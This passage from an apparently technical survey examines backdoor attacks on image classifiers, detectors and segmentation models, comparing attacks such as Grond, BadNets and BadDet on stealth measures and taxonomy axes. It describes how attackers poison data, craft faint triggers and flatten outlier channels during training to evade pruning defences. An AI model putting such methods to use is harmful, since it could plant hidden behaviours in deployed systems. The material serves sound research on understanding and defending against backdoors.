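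Grond was designed to avoid this weakness. Its trigger is one faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels in the main experiments. The attacker uses a separately trained clean network to compute a pattern that pushes images of any class towards the target class. The attacker then adds this pattern to some training images of the target class and leaves their correct labels unchanged. Because the pattern resembles features that the victim network already uses for that class, the network should need only small changes to respond to it.

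Grond's other component, Adversarial Backdoor Injection, requires control of training. After every pass through the training data, the attacker computes a Lipschitz value for each channel and looks for outliers within each layer. A channel counts as an outlier if

its value > layer mean + u × layer standard deviation,

where u is a fixed threshold. The attacker replaces an outlier's weights with the average weights of the layer, and training continues. (When Xu and Koffas set the weights to zero instead, training failed to converge.) Zheng and colleagues use nearly the same rule to find and delete backdoor channels, so the Grond attacker in effect runs the defence during training. Whenever a few channels begin to dominate, the attacker flattens them, and the network has to learn the backdoor through others.

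Removing the channels with high TAC exposed the ten earlier attacks, but with Grond it also lowered clean accuracy, which suggests that the backdoor shares its channels with the ordinary task.

Grond may still leave a different kind of trace. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the backdoored network's highest Lipschitz bound was 3.60, well below the clean network's 6.09. A defender who knew the usual range for clean networks of that design might find such a low value suspicious. This would not work on Tiny-ImageNet, where the two values were almost equal (4.33 and 4.19).

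Xu and Koffas also suggest that low separation in feature space is a by-product of the faint trigger and the spread-out weights. In their plots, at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the poisoned images mixed better with the target class with Adversarial Backdoor Injection than without it. At a 5% rate, however, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.435 for Grond, not far below that of BadNets, so spreading a backdoor over many channels does not guarantee that its images blend in with the target class.

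### Alternative triggers

If the trigger and its representation are separate properties, a defender might remove a network's response to one trigger and leave the stored backdoor in place. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They backdoored networks with BadNets, a blended image, WaNet and Input-Aware triggers, then looked for other patterns that would activate the same backdoors.

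They began by estimating a "backdoor direction" d in feature space, the average shift that the original trigger causes:

d = (mean of φ(T(x)) − mean of φ(x)) / (length of this difference).

To check this, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d without changing the images themselves. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the real trigger would have moved the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

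This works because moving the features by a distance s along d adds s × (w_t · d) to the target class's score, and w_t · d turned out to be large. The final layer receives only the features, so any change to the image that causes the same shift has the same effect.

Abad and colleagues then searched for such changes. Starting from a clean image, their method adjusts the pixels step by step to increase

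−ℓ( f(x), t ) + β × ( φ(x) · d ),

with a limit on how far any pixel may move. The first term rewards the target class as the answer, and the second rewards features that lie further along the backdoor direction. With a limit of 32 brightness levels, the resulting patterns succeeded on 92% to 100% of images on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, depending on the original attack.

Abad and colleagues applied two fine-tuning defences, BAN and NAD, to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the attack success rates afterwards.

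| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

They also tried a defence that assumes the defender has recovered the trigger and fine-tunes the network on correctly labelled images that carry it. The original trigger's success rate dropped close to chance, except for the Input-Aware attack, where the repair was incomplete. New patterns often still worked after the fine-tuning.

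Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences removed the trigger but not the backdoor. However, their new patterns are also adversarial examples. The method computes a separate pattern for each image, with full access to the network, and an ordinary clean network is vulnerable to that kind of attack too. They confirmed that the original triggers have no effect on clean networks, but they do not report running their search on one. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% is due to a surviving backdoor.

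Their other results are inconclusive. A standard adversarial attack aimed at the target class, not guided by d, succeeded on 98.18% of images on the BadNets network with a limit of 8 levels. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor makes such patterns easy to find. But when they ran an adversarial attack in which any wrong class counted as success, the target class was among the least common results, so the backdoor had not made it the nearest wrong class for most images.

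The guided patterns moved features further along d than the unguided ones did. However, d points into the target class's region, and an ordinary adversarial example for that class may move partly in the same direction. Abad and colleagues at one point define the backdoor region as every point the network assigns to the target class, which would include genuine images of that class. A stronger test would be to find one fixed pattern that works on many images in a backdoored network but not in a clean one. Abad and colleagues leave such universal patterns to future work.

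There is better evidence for the weaker claim that several patterns can activate one backdoor. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch rely on this, since their networks learn from partial triggers and respond to the complete one. Federated experiments by Lian and co-authors also found triggers that partly worked. A success rate near zero for the original trigger is therefore weak evidence that a repair has removed the backdoor.

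## Why attacks cannot be ranked in a single order

Ranking attacks from easiest to hardest to detect, or from weakest to most dangerous, would require combining each attack's values on several axes into one position. Some of those values have no order, and those that do often give conflicting rankings. Abbasi and colleagues decline to rank attacks for a less exact reason, stated briefly, that backdoor research covers several aspects at once.

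### Values without an order and measures that conflict

Trigger types such as "patch" and "warp" are different operations with no natural order. The injection stages occur in sequence, but a later stage does not mean a stronger attack. An attacker can poison the data without access to the model, and may be able to edit a finished model without any training data. False labels make a trigger easier to learn, while true labels make the poisoned images harder to spot, so the better choice depends on what the attacker needs.

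Attacks can be ranked by a measured quantity, such as the size of the change to an image, but there are several such quantities. Tajalli and colleagues measured how much different triggers change the images of CIFAR-100, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, "total change" is the sum of the changes to all 3,072 numbers in an image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and "largest change" is the biggest change to any one of them. "Blend" is the usual name for the blended-image attack of 2017.

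| Attack | Total change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.3 | 0.839 |
| BppAttack | 24.3 | 0.0196 |
| WaNet | 55.3 | 0.177 |
| Blend | 232 | 0.191 |

BadNets changes a few pixels a lot, while Blend changes every pixel a little. BadNets therefore makes the smaller change when measured by the total across all pixels, but the larger change when measured by the maximum at any one pixel.

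Here, one attack is quieter than another if it is no larger on any measure and smaller on at least one. By this definition, BppAttack is quieter than WaNet, and WaNet is quieter than Blend, but BadNets is neither quieter nor louder than any of the other three. The attacks therefore form only a partial order, in which some pairs are incomparable, whereas a ranking needs an order for every pair. Adding more measures does not help, because if two measures order a pair in opposite ways, they will still do so when there is a third.

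A weighted score would force a ranking, for example

score = total change + w × largest change.

BppAttack beats Blend for any positive weight w, but the place of BadNets depends on w:

- If w is below about 13, the order from quietest to loudest is BadNets, BppAttack, Blend.
- If w is between about 13 and 338, it is BppAttack, BadNets, Blend.
- If w is above about 338, it is BppAttack, Blend, BadNets.

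The attacks do not determine the weight w. Someone who scans images for extreme pixel values would choose a high w, and someone who cares about the overall alteration would choose a low one.

Human judgement produces yet another order. In Nguyen and Tran's viewing test, people mistook triggered images for clean ones 38.6% of the time for WaNet, 8.7% for patches, 2.3% for reflections and 1.4% for blends. Total change also ranks patches ahead of blends, but it would not predict WaNet's large lead over patches. If the score also counts clean images that people wrongly called triggered, reflections (7.7%) move slightly ahead of patches (7.4%).

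The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, BadNets has a slightly smaller total change (13.3) than DFBA (13.5), the attack that edits one channel per layer. On Imagenette, which Tajalli and colleagues scaled to 80 × 80 pixels, the BadNets figure rises to 73.3, while DFBA stays at 13.5 because its trigger has a fixed size.

### Why a tree does not work either

A tree sorts attacks into branches instead of ranking them, as a biologist sorts animals into classes, orders and families. If its levels are, in order, injection stage (three values), trigger type (four), labelling (two) and representation (four), the tree has 3 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 96 end points, though some of these combinations cannot occur.

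If representation is the lowest level of the tree, each of its values appears on 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 branches, so a reader looking for all the distributed backdoors would have to check 24 places. Moving representation to the top would group them together but scatter the values of another axis. With labelling at the bottom, for instance, "clean-label" would appear on 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 branches. A tree suits biology because species descend from common ancestors, but attacks have no comparable line of descent to determine which axis should come first. In a table of coordinates, a reader can sort by any column.

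A flat list of families has a related weakness, because an attack can belong to several families when their names come from different axes. Tajalli and colleagues group their ten attacks as patch/blend, imperceptible, adaptive, clean-label and supply-chain. Grond fits two of these families. Tajalli and colleagues put it under "clean-label", while Xu, Koffas and colleagues, who designed it, call it a supply-chain attack because the attacker controls training and delivers the finished model.

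### Ten attacks on four axes

The next table gives coordinates for the same ten attacks. The injection column shows whether the attacker changes the data, the training procedure or the parameters. DFST is the only attack not described so far. Its trigger is a filter that changes the style of the whole picture. An asterisk marks an entry that is disputed or fits only in part.

| Attack | Injection | Trigger | Labelling | Representation |
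|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data* | Patch | Dirty-label | Class-level* |
| Blend | Data | Blended or invisible | Dirty-label | Class-level* |
| WaNet | Training* | Transformation | Dirty-label | Distributed* |
| BppAttack | Training | Transformation | Dirty-label | Distributed* |
| Adap-Patch | Data | Patch | Dirty-label* | Class-level |
| Adap-Blend | Data | Blended or invisible | Dirty-label* | Class-level |
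| Narcissus | Data | Blended or invisible | Clean-label | Class-level* |
| Grond | Training | Blended or invisible | Clean-label | Distributed |
| DFST | Training | Transformation | Dirty-label | Distributed* |
| DFBA | Parameters | Patch | No poisoned images | Hijacked |

BadNets has an asterisk for injection because Gu and colleagues give their attacker control of the training as well as the data. WaNet has one because Abbasi and colleagues list it as data poisoning, whereas Nguyen and Tran give their attacker "total control over the training process". Blend's entry is clear because the attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* knows neither the network nor the training data and can only add some images with the target label. The two Adap attacks have an asterisk for labelling because some training images with the trigger keep their correct labels.

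Most of the disputes concern representation. BadNets and Blend have an asterisk there because their triggered images usually form a separate cluster. BadNets could also fairly be described as using "a few dedicated channels", since Gu and colleagues found dedicated neurons in their traffic-sign network. WaNet, BppAttack and DFST are classed as "distributed" because of their trigger type, but Xu, Koffas and colleagues removed all three backdoors from a CIFAR-10 network by pruning channels with outlying Lipschitz bounds.

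Narcissus shows that the entry can depend on the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.491 at a rate of 5%, which means the clusters were clearly separate. At 0.3%, the score was −0.007, and there were no separate clusters. The attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time at both rates.

Ten attacks make 45 pairs. Taking the table at face value, the pairs differ as follows:

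| Number of axes on which the attacks differ | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | WaNet and BppAttack |
| 1 | 6 | BadNets and Blend |
| 2 | 6 | BadNets and Narcissus |
| 3 | 16 | BadNets and DFBA |
| 4 | 12 | BadNets and Grond |

BadNets differs from Blend only in trigger type, and from DFBA on the other three axes. These counts depend on disputed entries. If BadNets is classified as an attack through the training procedure, as in the original paper, it differs from Blend on two axes.

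### What a controlled comparison requires

A difference in results between two attacks can be attributed to one axis only if the attacks match on all the others. Just six of the 45 pairs do, and even those can differ in ways the table does not show. Blend and Narcissus, for example, differ only in labelling according to the table, but Blend's trigger is an arbitrary picture, while Narcissus uses a computed pattern that resembles the target class. Comparing their success rates would therefore not isolate the effect of the labels.

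It is better to change one feature of one attack, as Zeng and colleagues did when they tested the same BadNets trigger with false labels and with true ones. Researchers must also keep the dataset, network, number of poisoned images, target class and training schedule the same. They should repeat the test with several random seeds, since a single run may be unusual.

Attacks cannot always be compared at the same poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues wanted to compare attacks at rates of 5% and 0.3%. Clean-label attacks could not reach 5% on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, because no class makes up that much of either dataset, so the study used 0.7% and 0.4% respectively. On CIFAR-10, it used 2% instead of 0.3% for WaNet and BppAttack because networks had difficulty learning them at the lower rate.

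Published results rarely come close to this standard. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and concluded that differences in datasets, networks, attacks and assumptions make a fair comparison nearly impossible. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks, and found that how well a defence worked varied substantially with the set-up.

### Footprints in the image, the features and the parameters

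In their October 2026 study, Tajalli and colleagues used one protocol to examine the stealth of all ten attacks. Researchers often claim stealth after testing it in only one way. In the full sense, stealth is the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a clean one by any means. Nobody can observe this, because nobody can try every means. Tajalli and colleagues therefore measured "footprints", the measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, in three "spaces": the image, the network's features and its parameters. They did not define stealth by which defences an attack evades, because an attack can evade a defence and still leave traces.

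The main experiments used ResNet-18 on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. Nine attacks at two poisoning rates make 72 backdoored networks. DFBA, which has no poisoning rate, adds one per dataset, for a total of 76. The study used 16 measures:

- Ten for the image, including total change, largest change and several scores that approximate human perception.
- Three for the features: the silhouette score, a ratio of the groups' spread to the distance between them, and DSWD, which measures how far the trigger shifts the distribution of features.
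- Three for the parameters: the Lipschitz bound, the trigger-activated change (TAC) and TUP, which combines the two for each channel.

Tajalli and colleagues ranked the networks within each dataset on each measure, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest, and then averaged these ranks for each attack and space.

| Attack | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
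| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the image column, Adap-Patch in the features column and Grond in the parameters column. The figures are relative to these ten attacks, so adding an eleventh could change them all. DFBA's feature score uses only DSWD, because the other two feature measures require poisoned training images.

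Under the partial order from the start of this section, one attack is quieter than another if its value is no larger in any column and smaller in at least one. This is true of only nine of the 45 pairs, and Grond is the quieter attack in four of them, against Blend, Adap-Blend, Narcissus and DFST. The other 36 pairs are incomparable. No attack is quieter than WaNet, BppAttack, Adap-Patch or Grond.

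The attacks could be ranked by their average across the three columns or by their worst column, and the two rankings differ. Narcissus is sixth by average and ninth by worst column, while Blend is seventh by average and third by worst column. Grond is first and Adap-Patch second in both rankings. Tajalli and colleagues describe Grond as the most balanced attack for this reason, but they warn against reading their results as a leaderboard because the attackers have very different powers.

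The raw measurements for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, at a 5% poisoning rate, show that an attack can be inconspicuous in one space and conspicuous in others. Its total change to the image was 24.6, about a tenth of Blend's 230. But its silhouette score was 0.500, slightly higher than Blend's 0.473, and its highest Lipschitz bound was 9.42, compared with 6.49 for Blend and 6.09 for a clean network. Xu, Koffas and colleagues had conjectured that a trigger that changes the pixels very little gives the network little signal, so the network has to respond to it more strongly. The new measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

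Attacks with the same coordinates can also have very different footprints. WaNet, BppAttack and DFST match on all four axes in the table of attacks, but their image footprints are 0.31, 0.15 and 0.86. The trigger axis records the kind of operation but not its strength.

### How far the measures agree

If all 16 measures reflected a single underlying quantity, they would put the 76 networks in roughly the same order. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings. It is +1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows the average correlation between measures, first within each dataset and then for all datasets together. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the average for all datasets together.

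| Measures compared | Within datasets | All together | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features with features | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameters with parameters | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Image with features | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with parameters | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Features with parameters | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

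The intervals are wide because networks with the same attack resemble one another, so 76 networks provide much less evidence than 76 independent cases would. Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this by recomputing the averages 2,000 times, each time drawing ten attacks at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping all networks of each attack drawn.

Measures agree more within a space than across spaces, with an average gap of 0.50 (interval 0.28 to 0.62). Part of this gap exists because some measures are calculated from others. Removing three such measures shrinks the gap to 0.35, but its interval (0.09 to 0.52) still excludes zero.

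The evidence that small changes to the image leave large footprints in the parameters is weaker. The average correlation between image and parameter measures is negative, but its interval includes zero. One pair, total change and TUP, is clearly negatively correlated, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. A small change to the image does not imply a small footprint in the parameters, but ten attacks are too few to tell whether it usually implies a large one.

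Measures of the same space can conflict too. When the poisoning rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10 fell from 5% to 0.3%, the silhouette score dropped from 0.507 to 0.355, which suggests a stealthier attack, but DSWD rose from 2.01 to 2.54, which suggests a less stealthy one. DFBA has by far the highest TAC on CIFAR-10, but its TUP is 10.2, lower than the 16.2 for BadNets at 5%. The study averages TUP over all the channels of the last convolutional layer, and DFBA uses only one of them.

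Even a ranking by one measure may change when the networks are retrained. Tajalli and colleagues trained BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack networks with five random seeds each and compared the orders using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For TUP, τ was 1.00, so the order never changed. For the Lipschitz bound, it was −0.07, so a given pair of attacks was in the same order in two sets of runs only about half the time.

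The order also depends on the network. The feature-space rankings of eight attacks on ResNet-18 and VGG16 agreed on about 87% of pairs of attacks (τ = 0.73). The rankings on ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer agreed on only about 68% (τ = 0.35). The study has no parameter measurements for the transformer, because TAC and the Lipschitz bound are designed for the channels of convolutional networks.

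### Failed attacks look stealthy

Some of the disagreement with the transformer arises because two attacks mostly failed on it. WaNet succeeded only 22.12% of the time and BppAttack 3.47%. BppAttack left a much smaller footprint on the transformer, with a DSWD of 0.022 compared with 1.91 on ResNet-18, because it had implanted hardly any backdoor.

The same thing happened on ResNet-18. With 5% of Imagenette poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 73.6% of the time and had a TAC of 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, its success rate was 1.02% and its TAC 0.394. The second TAC alone would make the failed attack look exceptionally well hidden. Partial failure has a milder effect. In five WaNet runs that differed only in random seed, the success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two runs with weaker backdoors also had smaller footprints.

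Tajalli and colleagues warn against presenting a small footprint as evidence of stealth when the success rate is low. To check their conclusions, they repeated the ranking without the 15 networks whose success rate was below 60%, and then without the 25 below 80%. BppAttack, Adap-Patch and Grond still had the smallest footprints in their respective spaces. The correlation between image and parameter measures became slightly more negative (−0.32 with the 60% limit), so failed attacks did not cause the two measures to disagree.

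However, the stricter limit left only one network each for Adap-Patch and Grond. Tajalli and colleagues trained 14 more networks for each attack, with different seeds and target classes. The results held for most measures, but on DSWD and TAC the two attacks overlapped with the four comparison attacks, so their lead depends partly on the choice of measure.

The partial order can include both success rate and footprint. One network is then better for the attacker than another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. A small footprint in the image almost never conflicts with a high success rate, since BppAttack and DFBA combine very small changes with success rates close to 100%. In the features and parameters, the smallest footprints come with lower success rates. The network with the smallest feature footprint, an Adap-Patch network on Tiny-ImageNet, had a success rate of 41.6%.

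### Is Grond stealthy everywhere?

In 2025, Xu, Koffas and colleagues concluded that Grond was the only one of the 13 attacks they compared that was stealthy in the image, the features and the parameters. The later study found that no attack had the smallest footprint in all three, and Grond's image footprint was near the middle of the range. Xu and Stjepan Picek worked on both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.

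Xu, Koffas and colleagues gave each attack a yes or no for each space, which requires a threshold, while Tajalli and colleagues measured attacks relative to one another. An attack can pass a threshold without being the stealthiest. A person could easily miss Grond's trigger, whose largest change on CIFAR-10 is 0.0348, or about 9 brightness levels out of 255. But the trigger covers the whole image, so its total change is 87.6, more than three times that of BppAttack.

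The papers agree on the parameters. The highest Lipschitz bound in each of 15 Grond networks was between 3.44 and 4.60, whereas it was at least 6.04 in each of 28 networks with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or BppAttack.

The claim about features is the most doubtful. Grond's average feature footprint of 0.33 is the second smallest in the table, but that average includes several networks in which the attack worked poorly, such as one on Imagenette with a success rate of 1.81%. Only one Grond network among the 76 networks in the main experiments had a success rate above 80%, and its poisoned images were nearly as easy to separate from clean ones as those of BadNets.

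## Where the axes overlap and what they leave out

Many of the 96 combinations of injection stage, trigger type, labelling and representation make no sense, so the axes are not independent, although Abbasi and colleagues call them that. The axes also leave out some important differences between real attacks.

### Overlaps between the axes

Whether the labelling axis applies depends on the injection stage. An attacker who flips bits in memory supplies no training images, so there are no labels to classify as true or false. If labelling applies only to dataset poisoning, that stage allows 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations of trigger type, labelling and representation. The other two stages together allow 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations of stage, trigger type and representation, for a total of 64.

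Even this rule has exceptions. In the federated attack with green cars, the malicious participant trains on cars labelled as birds, yet Abbasi and colleagues list the attack under parameter modification, where the rule would leave labelling blank. Conversely, an attacker can poison training data that has no labels to falsify. Kuniyilh and Machacy describe such attacks on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar images similar feature vectors and needs no class labels.

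Because of this overlap, a blank entry for labelling could mean either that labelling does not apply or that nobody recorded it. A third value, "no labelled images", would remove the ambiguity if it depended on what the attacker supplies rather than on the injection stage.

"Parameter hijacking", a value on the representation axis, largely repeats "parameter modification" on the injection axis. The survey cites seven attack papers under hijacking, and five of them also appear under parameter modification. If the two values always went together, dataset poisoning would allow 24 combinations, parameter modification 4 and injection at inference 12, for a total of 40. Injection at inference may not cover any backdoors, and excluding it would reduce the total to 28.

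This overlap makes attacks look more different than they are. BadNets and DFBA differ on three axes in the table of ten attacks, but all three differences arise because the DFBA attacker edits weights. The entry "hijacked" hides differences, since it covers both DFBA, which edits one channel per layer, and BadEncoder, which retrains a whole encoder. The number of channels that carry the backdoor would be a more useful entry.

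"Instance-specific" is listed under representation, but it describes the trigger. It can be combined with any trigger type, because an attacker can compute a patch, a faint pattern or a warp from the image. The Input-Aware and steganographic attacks both have this value, so a reader learns that their triggers vary but not whether the two networks encode them in the same way. Moving the value to the trigger axis as a yes-or-no entry would leave room on the representation axis to describe the encoding.

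"Distributed" has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a reader could often guess it from the trigger type. That leaves only "class-level", which the BadNets measurements contradict.

### The attacker's goal

The four axes also leave out what the attacker wants the model to do. In their 2020 survey, Li and colleagues describe this with a function S, which takes an image's correct label y and returns the label the attacker wants. Three kinds of goal are common in image classification:

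- One target for every class: S(y) = t.
- All-to-all: S(y) depends on y. With K classes numbered from 0, for example, S(y) = (y + 1) mod K shifts every image to the next class.
- Source-specific: S(y) = t for images of a chosen source class, and S(y) = y for all others.

The stop-sign attack in BadNets was source-specific, and the digit experiments were either source-specific or all-to-all. Later papers often test the same patch with a single target shared by all classes. All these attacks have the same classification on the four axes.

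The goal changes how success should be measured. The general formula is

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x; τ)) = S(y) ],

counting only images whose label the attacker wants to change. Suppose a source-specific attack turns every triggered CIFAR-10 truck into an airplane and affects nothing else. It succeeds on all 1,000 trucks in the test set. If the tester counted all 9,000 images that are not airplanes, as for an attack on every class, this perfect attack would score only 11%.

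An attacker can also use several triggers to reach several targets. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K its own faint trigger, so the attacker can make the model predict any class. Poisoning each class separately would be conspicuous, because even 120 images per class would make up about 10% of the training set. *IU* instead links similar classes in a graph and uses a graph neural network to generate related triggers for them. The poisoned images for one class then help the victim's network learn the triggers of similar classes.

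The attack reached an average success rate of up to 91.3% with 0.16% of the images poisoned, or about two per class. Some of this success may come from the triggers themselves rather than the poisoning, because Lin and colleagues optimised them to fool a clean, pre-trained ResNet-18, and their main victim model was also a ResNet-18. Testing the triggers on a network trained without poisoned images would show how much the backdoor adds.

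IU has the same coordinates for injection, trigger type and labelling as the 2017 blended-image attack. These coordinates leave out the number of target classes, which is one for the 2017 attack and a thousand for IU.

### Several triggers in one model

Different attackers could poison the same dataset without knowing about each other. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated this by planting ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, including the BadNets patch, a blended image, WaNet and the Input-Aware trigger. Each trigger had its own share of the poisoned images, all of which had false labels.

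The table shows the average success rate of the ten triggers over four networks, two convolutional and two vision transformers. In the last column, each trigger has its own randomly chosen target.

| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | One shared target | Next class (all-to-all) | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
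| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

When the triggers shared a target and there were enough poisoned images, they did not interfere with each other. On ResNet-18, ten triggers in one network had an average attack success rate of 97.95%, compared with 97.96% when each trigger had its own network and ten times as many poisoned images. Clean accuracy was 92.88% with ten triggers and averaged 93.11% with one.

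The all-to-all goal did worst at low rates, probably because the network must learn ten rules per trigger instead of one. With ten images per trigger, it trains on about one example of each rule. Even with plenty of images, the network has to recognise the original class before it can shift the label, so errors on clean images limit the attack. The BadNets patch reached 98.0% on the larger transformer (clean accuracy 98.54%) but only 86.0% on ResNet-18 (clean accuracy 90.66%).

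With random targets at the 10% rate, eight of the ten triggers succeeded at least 88% of the time. The BadNets patch succeeded only 51.61% of the time, and Adv, a slightly altered version of that patch, 41.76%. Both had succeeded almost every time with a shared target, so the network probably confused the two patches and divided the images between their targets. The trigger and the goal therefore interact, which a classification that describes each attack separately cannot show.

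When attackers took turns and the network trained on each trigger for ten passes through the data, later triggers often erased earlier ones. The success rate of a one-pixel trigger fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after training on the BadNets patch, and to 2.48% after the next trigger. But a later trigger could also restore an earlier one. The BadNets patch's success rate had dropped to 45% but returned to 100% after the network learned the Input-Aware trigger. Li, He and colleagues attribute this recovery to similar pixel patterns.

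They also combined a patch, an Input-Aware trigger, an image filter and a warp into one hybrid trigger, which succeeded at least 90% of the time. Such a trigger doesn't fit into a single category on the trigger-type axis.

Each set of coordinates describes one backdoor, not a whole model. Describing a model with ten backdoors takes ten sets, each recorded with that backdoor's goal, and a note of which triggers also activate other backdoors.

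### Hiding and inventing objects

Target task is the fifth axis in the survey's scheme, and it matters most when the output is more than a single label. An object detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Researchers judge a box's position by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a 100 × 100 box sits 25 pixels too far right, its IoU is 7,500 / 12,500 = 0.6, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP), which penalises both missed objects and false detections, replaces clean accuracy.

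*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four goals for attacks on detectors and tested them on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using the PASCAL VOC and COCO datasets. The class in the main experiments was "person". Each range in the table covers both detectors and both datasets.

| Goal | Position of the trigger | Change to the training labels | Poisoning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
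| Invent an object | Random | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95.4–98.3% |
| Misclassify nearby objects | Corner of each object | Change the object's class to "person" | 30% | 59.4–88.2% |
| Misclassify all objects | Corner of the image | Change every class to "person" | 30% | 47.4–75.7% |
| Hide an object | Corner of each person | Delete the "person" boxes | 20% | 55.3–80.0% |

Making a detector report a nonexistent object was the easiest attack, even though it used the lowest poisoning rate and the smallest trigger. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like, whereas hiding a person means cancelling out the person's own features. To check that the trigger was not simply covering people up, they also tested it on detectors without a backdoor, where it hid fewer than 5% of people.

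The attacker's goal also affected how well the backdoor survived fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues took Faster R-CNN detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. Attacks that made the detector report nonexistent objects still succeeded 93.8% of the time, and those that hid real objects 63.0%, but the two misclassification attacks fell to 18.1% and 13.9%. The target-task axis would label all four attacks "object detection".

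The terms "target class" and "dirty-label" fit object detection poorly. Chan and colleagues call "person" the target class even when the attack aims to hide people, so the term refers to the victim class rather than the output the attacker wants. "Dirty-label" usually means that an image is labelled with the wrong class, but a hiding attack deletes a correct label without replacing it.

The distinction between dirty-label and clean-label attacks is still useful. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) made object detectors miss real objects and detect nonexistent ones without changing any labels. They report a success rate above 92% on COCO with 5% of the images poisoned.

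Attack success rates on object detectors are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Chan and colleagues count objects, while *DETOUR* (2026) counts images. In *DETOUR*, a hiding attack succeeds only if every object of the chosen class in the image goes undetected, whereas a misclassification attack succeeds if at least one box gets the wrong class. If an attack makes the detector miss four of the five people in a photograph, Chan and colleagues would record 80% and *DETOUR* 0%. If it misclassifies one of five cars, the figures would be 20% and 100%.

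A high success rate for hiding attacks can also be meaningless. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) tested detectors that look for whatever objects a text prompt names. Every hiding attack scored 100%, in many cases possibly because the detector had stopped finding the targeted class even in clean images. The paper therefore counts an attack as successful only if the trigger at least halves the detector's precision score for that class and the score on clean images is higher than it was before the detector was trained on the new data.

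An attacker does not always have to choose a goal before training. *AnywhereDoor* (2024) describes a single backdoor that can make a detector invent objects, or hide or misclassify either one class or everything in the image. A classification that records the attacker's goal would therefore have to allow several goals for one attack. The backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by 1.2 to 3.2 points across three detectors and two datasets.

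### Changing the class of individual pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road", "car" or "sky". A simple way to extend BadNets to this task is to change the labels of the whole image. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed a fine-grained attack that mislabels only the pixels of chosen objects and leaves the other labels correct. One of its triggers was a black stripe at the edge of the image.

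The object-free attack, published in 2023, lets the attacker choose the victim when using the backdoor. According to *RePAIR* (2026), the attacker varies the victim class and the trigger's position during training, but always places the trigger on the victim. At test time, the model classifies any object carrying the trigger as the fixed target class.

Putting a digital patch exactly on a moving car is difficult in practice. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that places the trigger elsewhere in the scene, and the model then mislabels all pixels of the victim class. This works because segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings to classify it. The attack is easier to learn when the trigger is close to the victim, so Lan and colleagues developed a separate training method for distant triggers.

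*ConSeg* (2025) also uses the surroundings. Its trigger is an ordinary object in the scene, such as a motorcycle.

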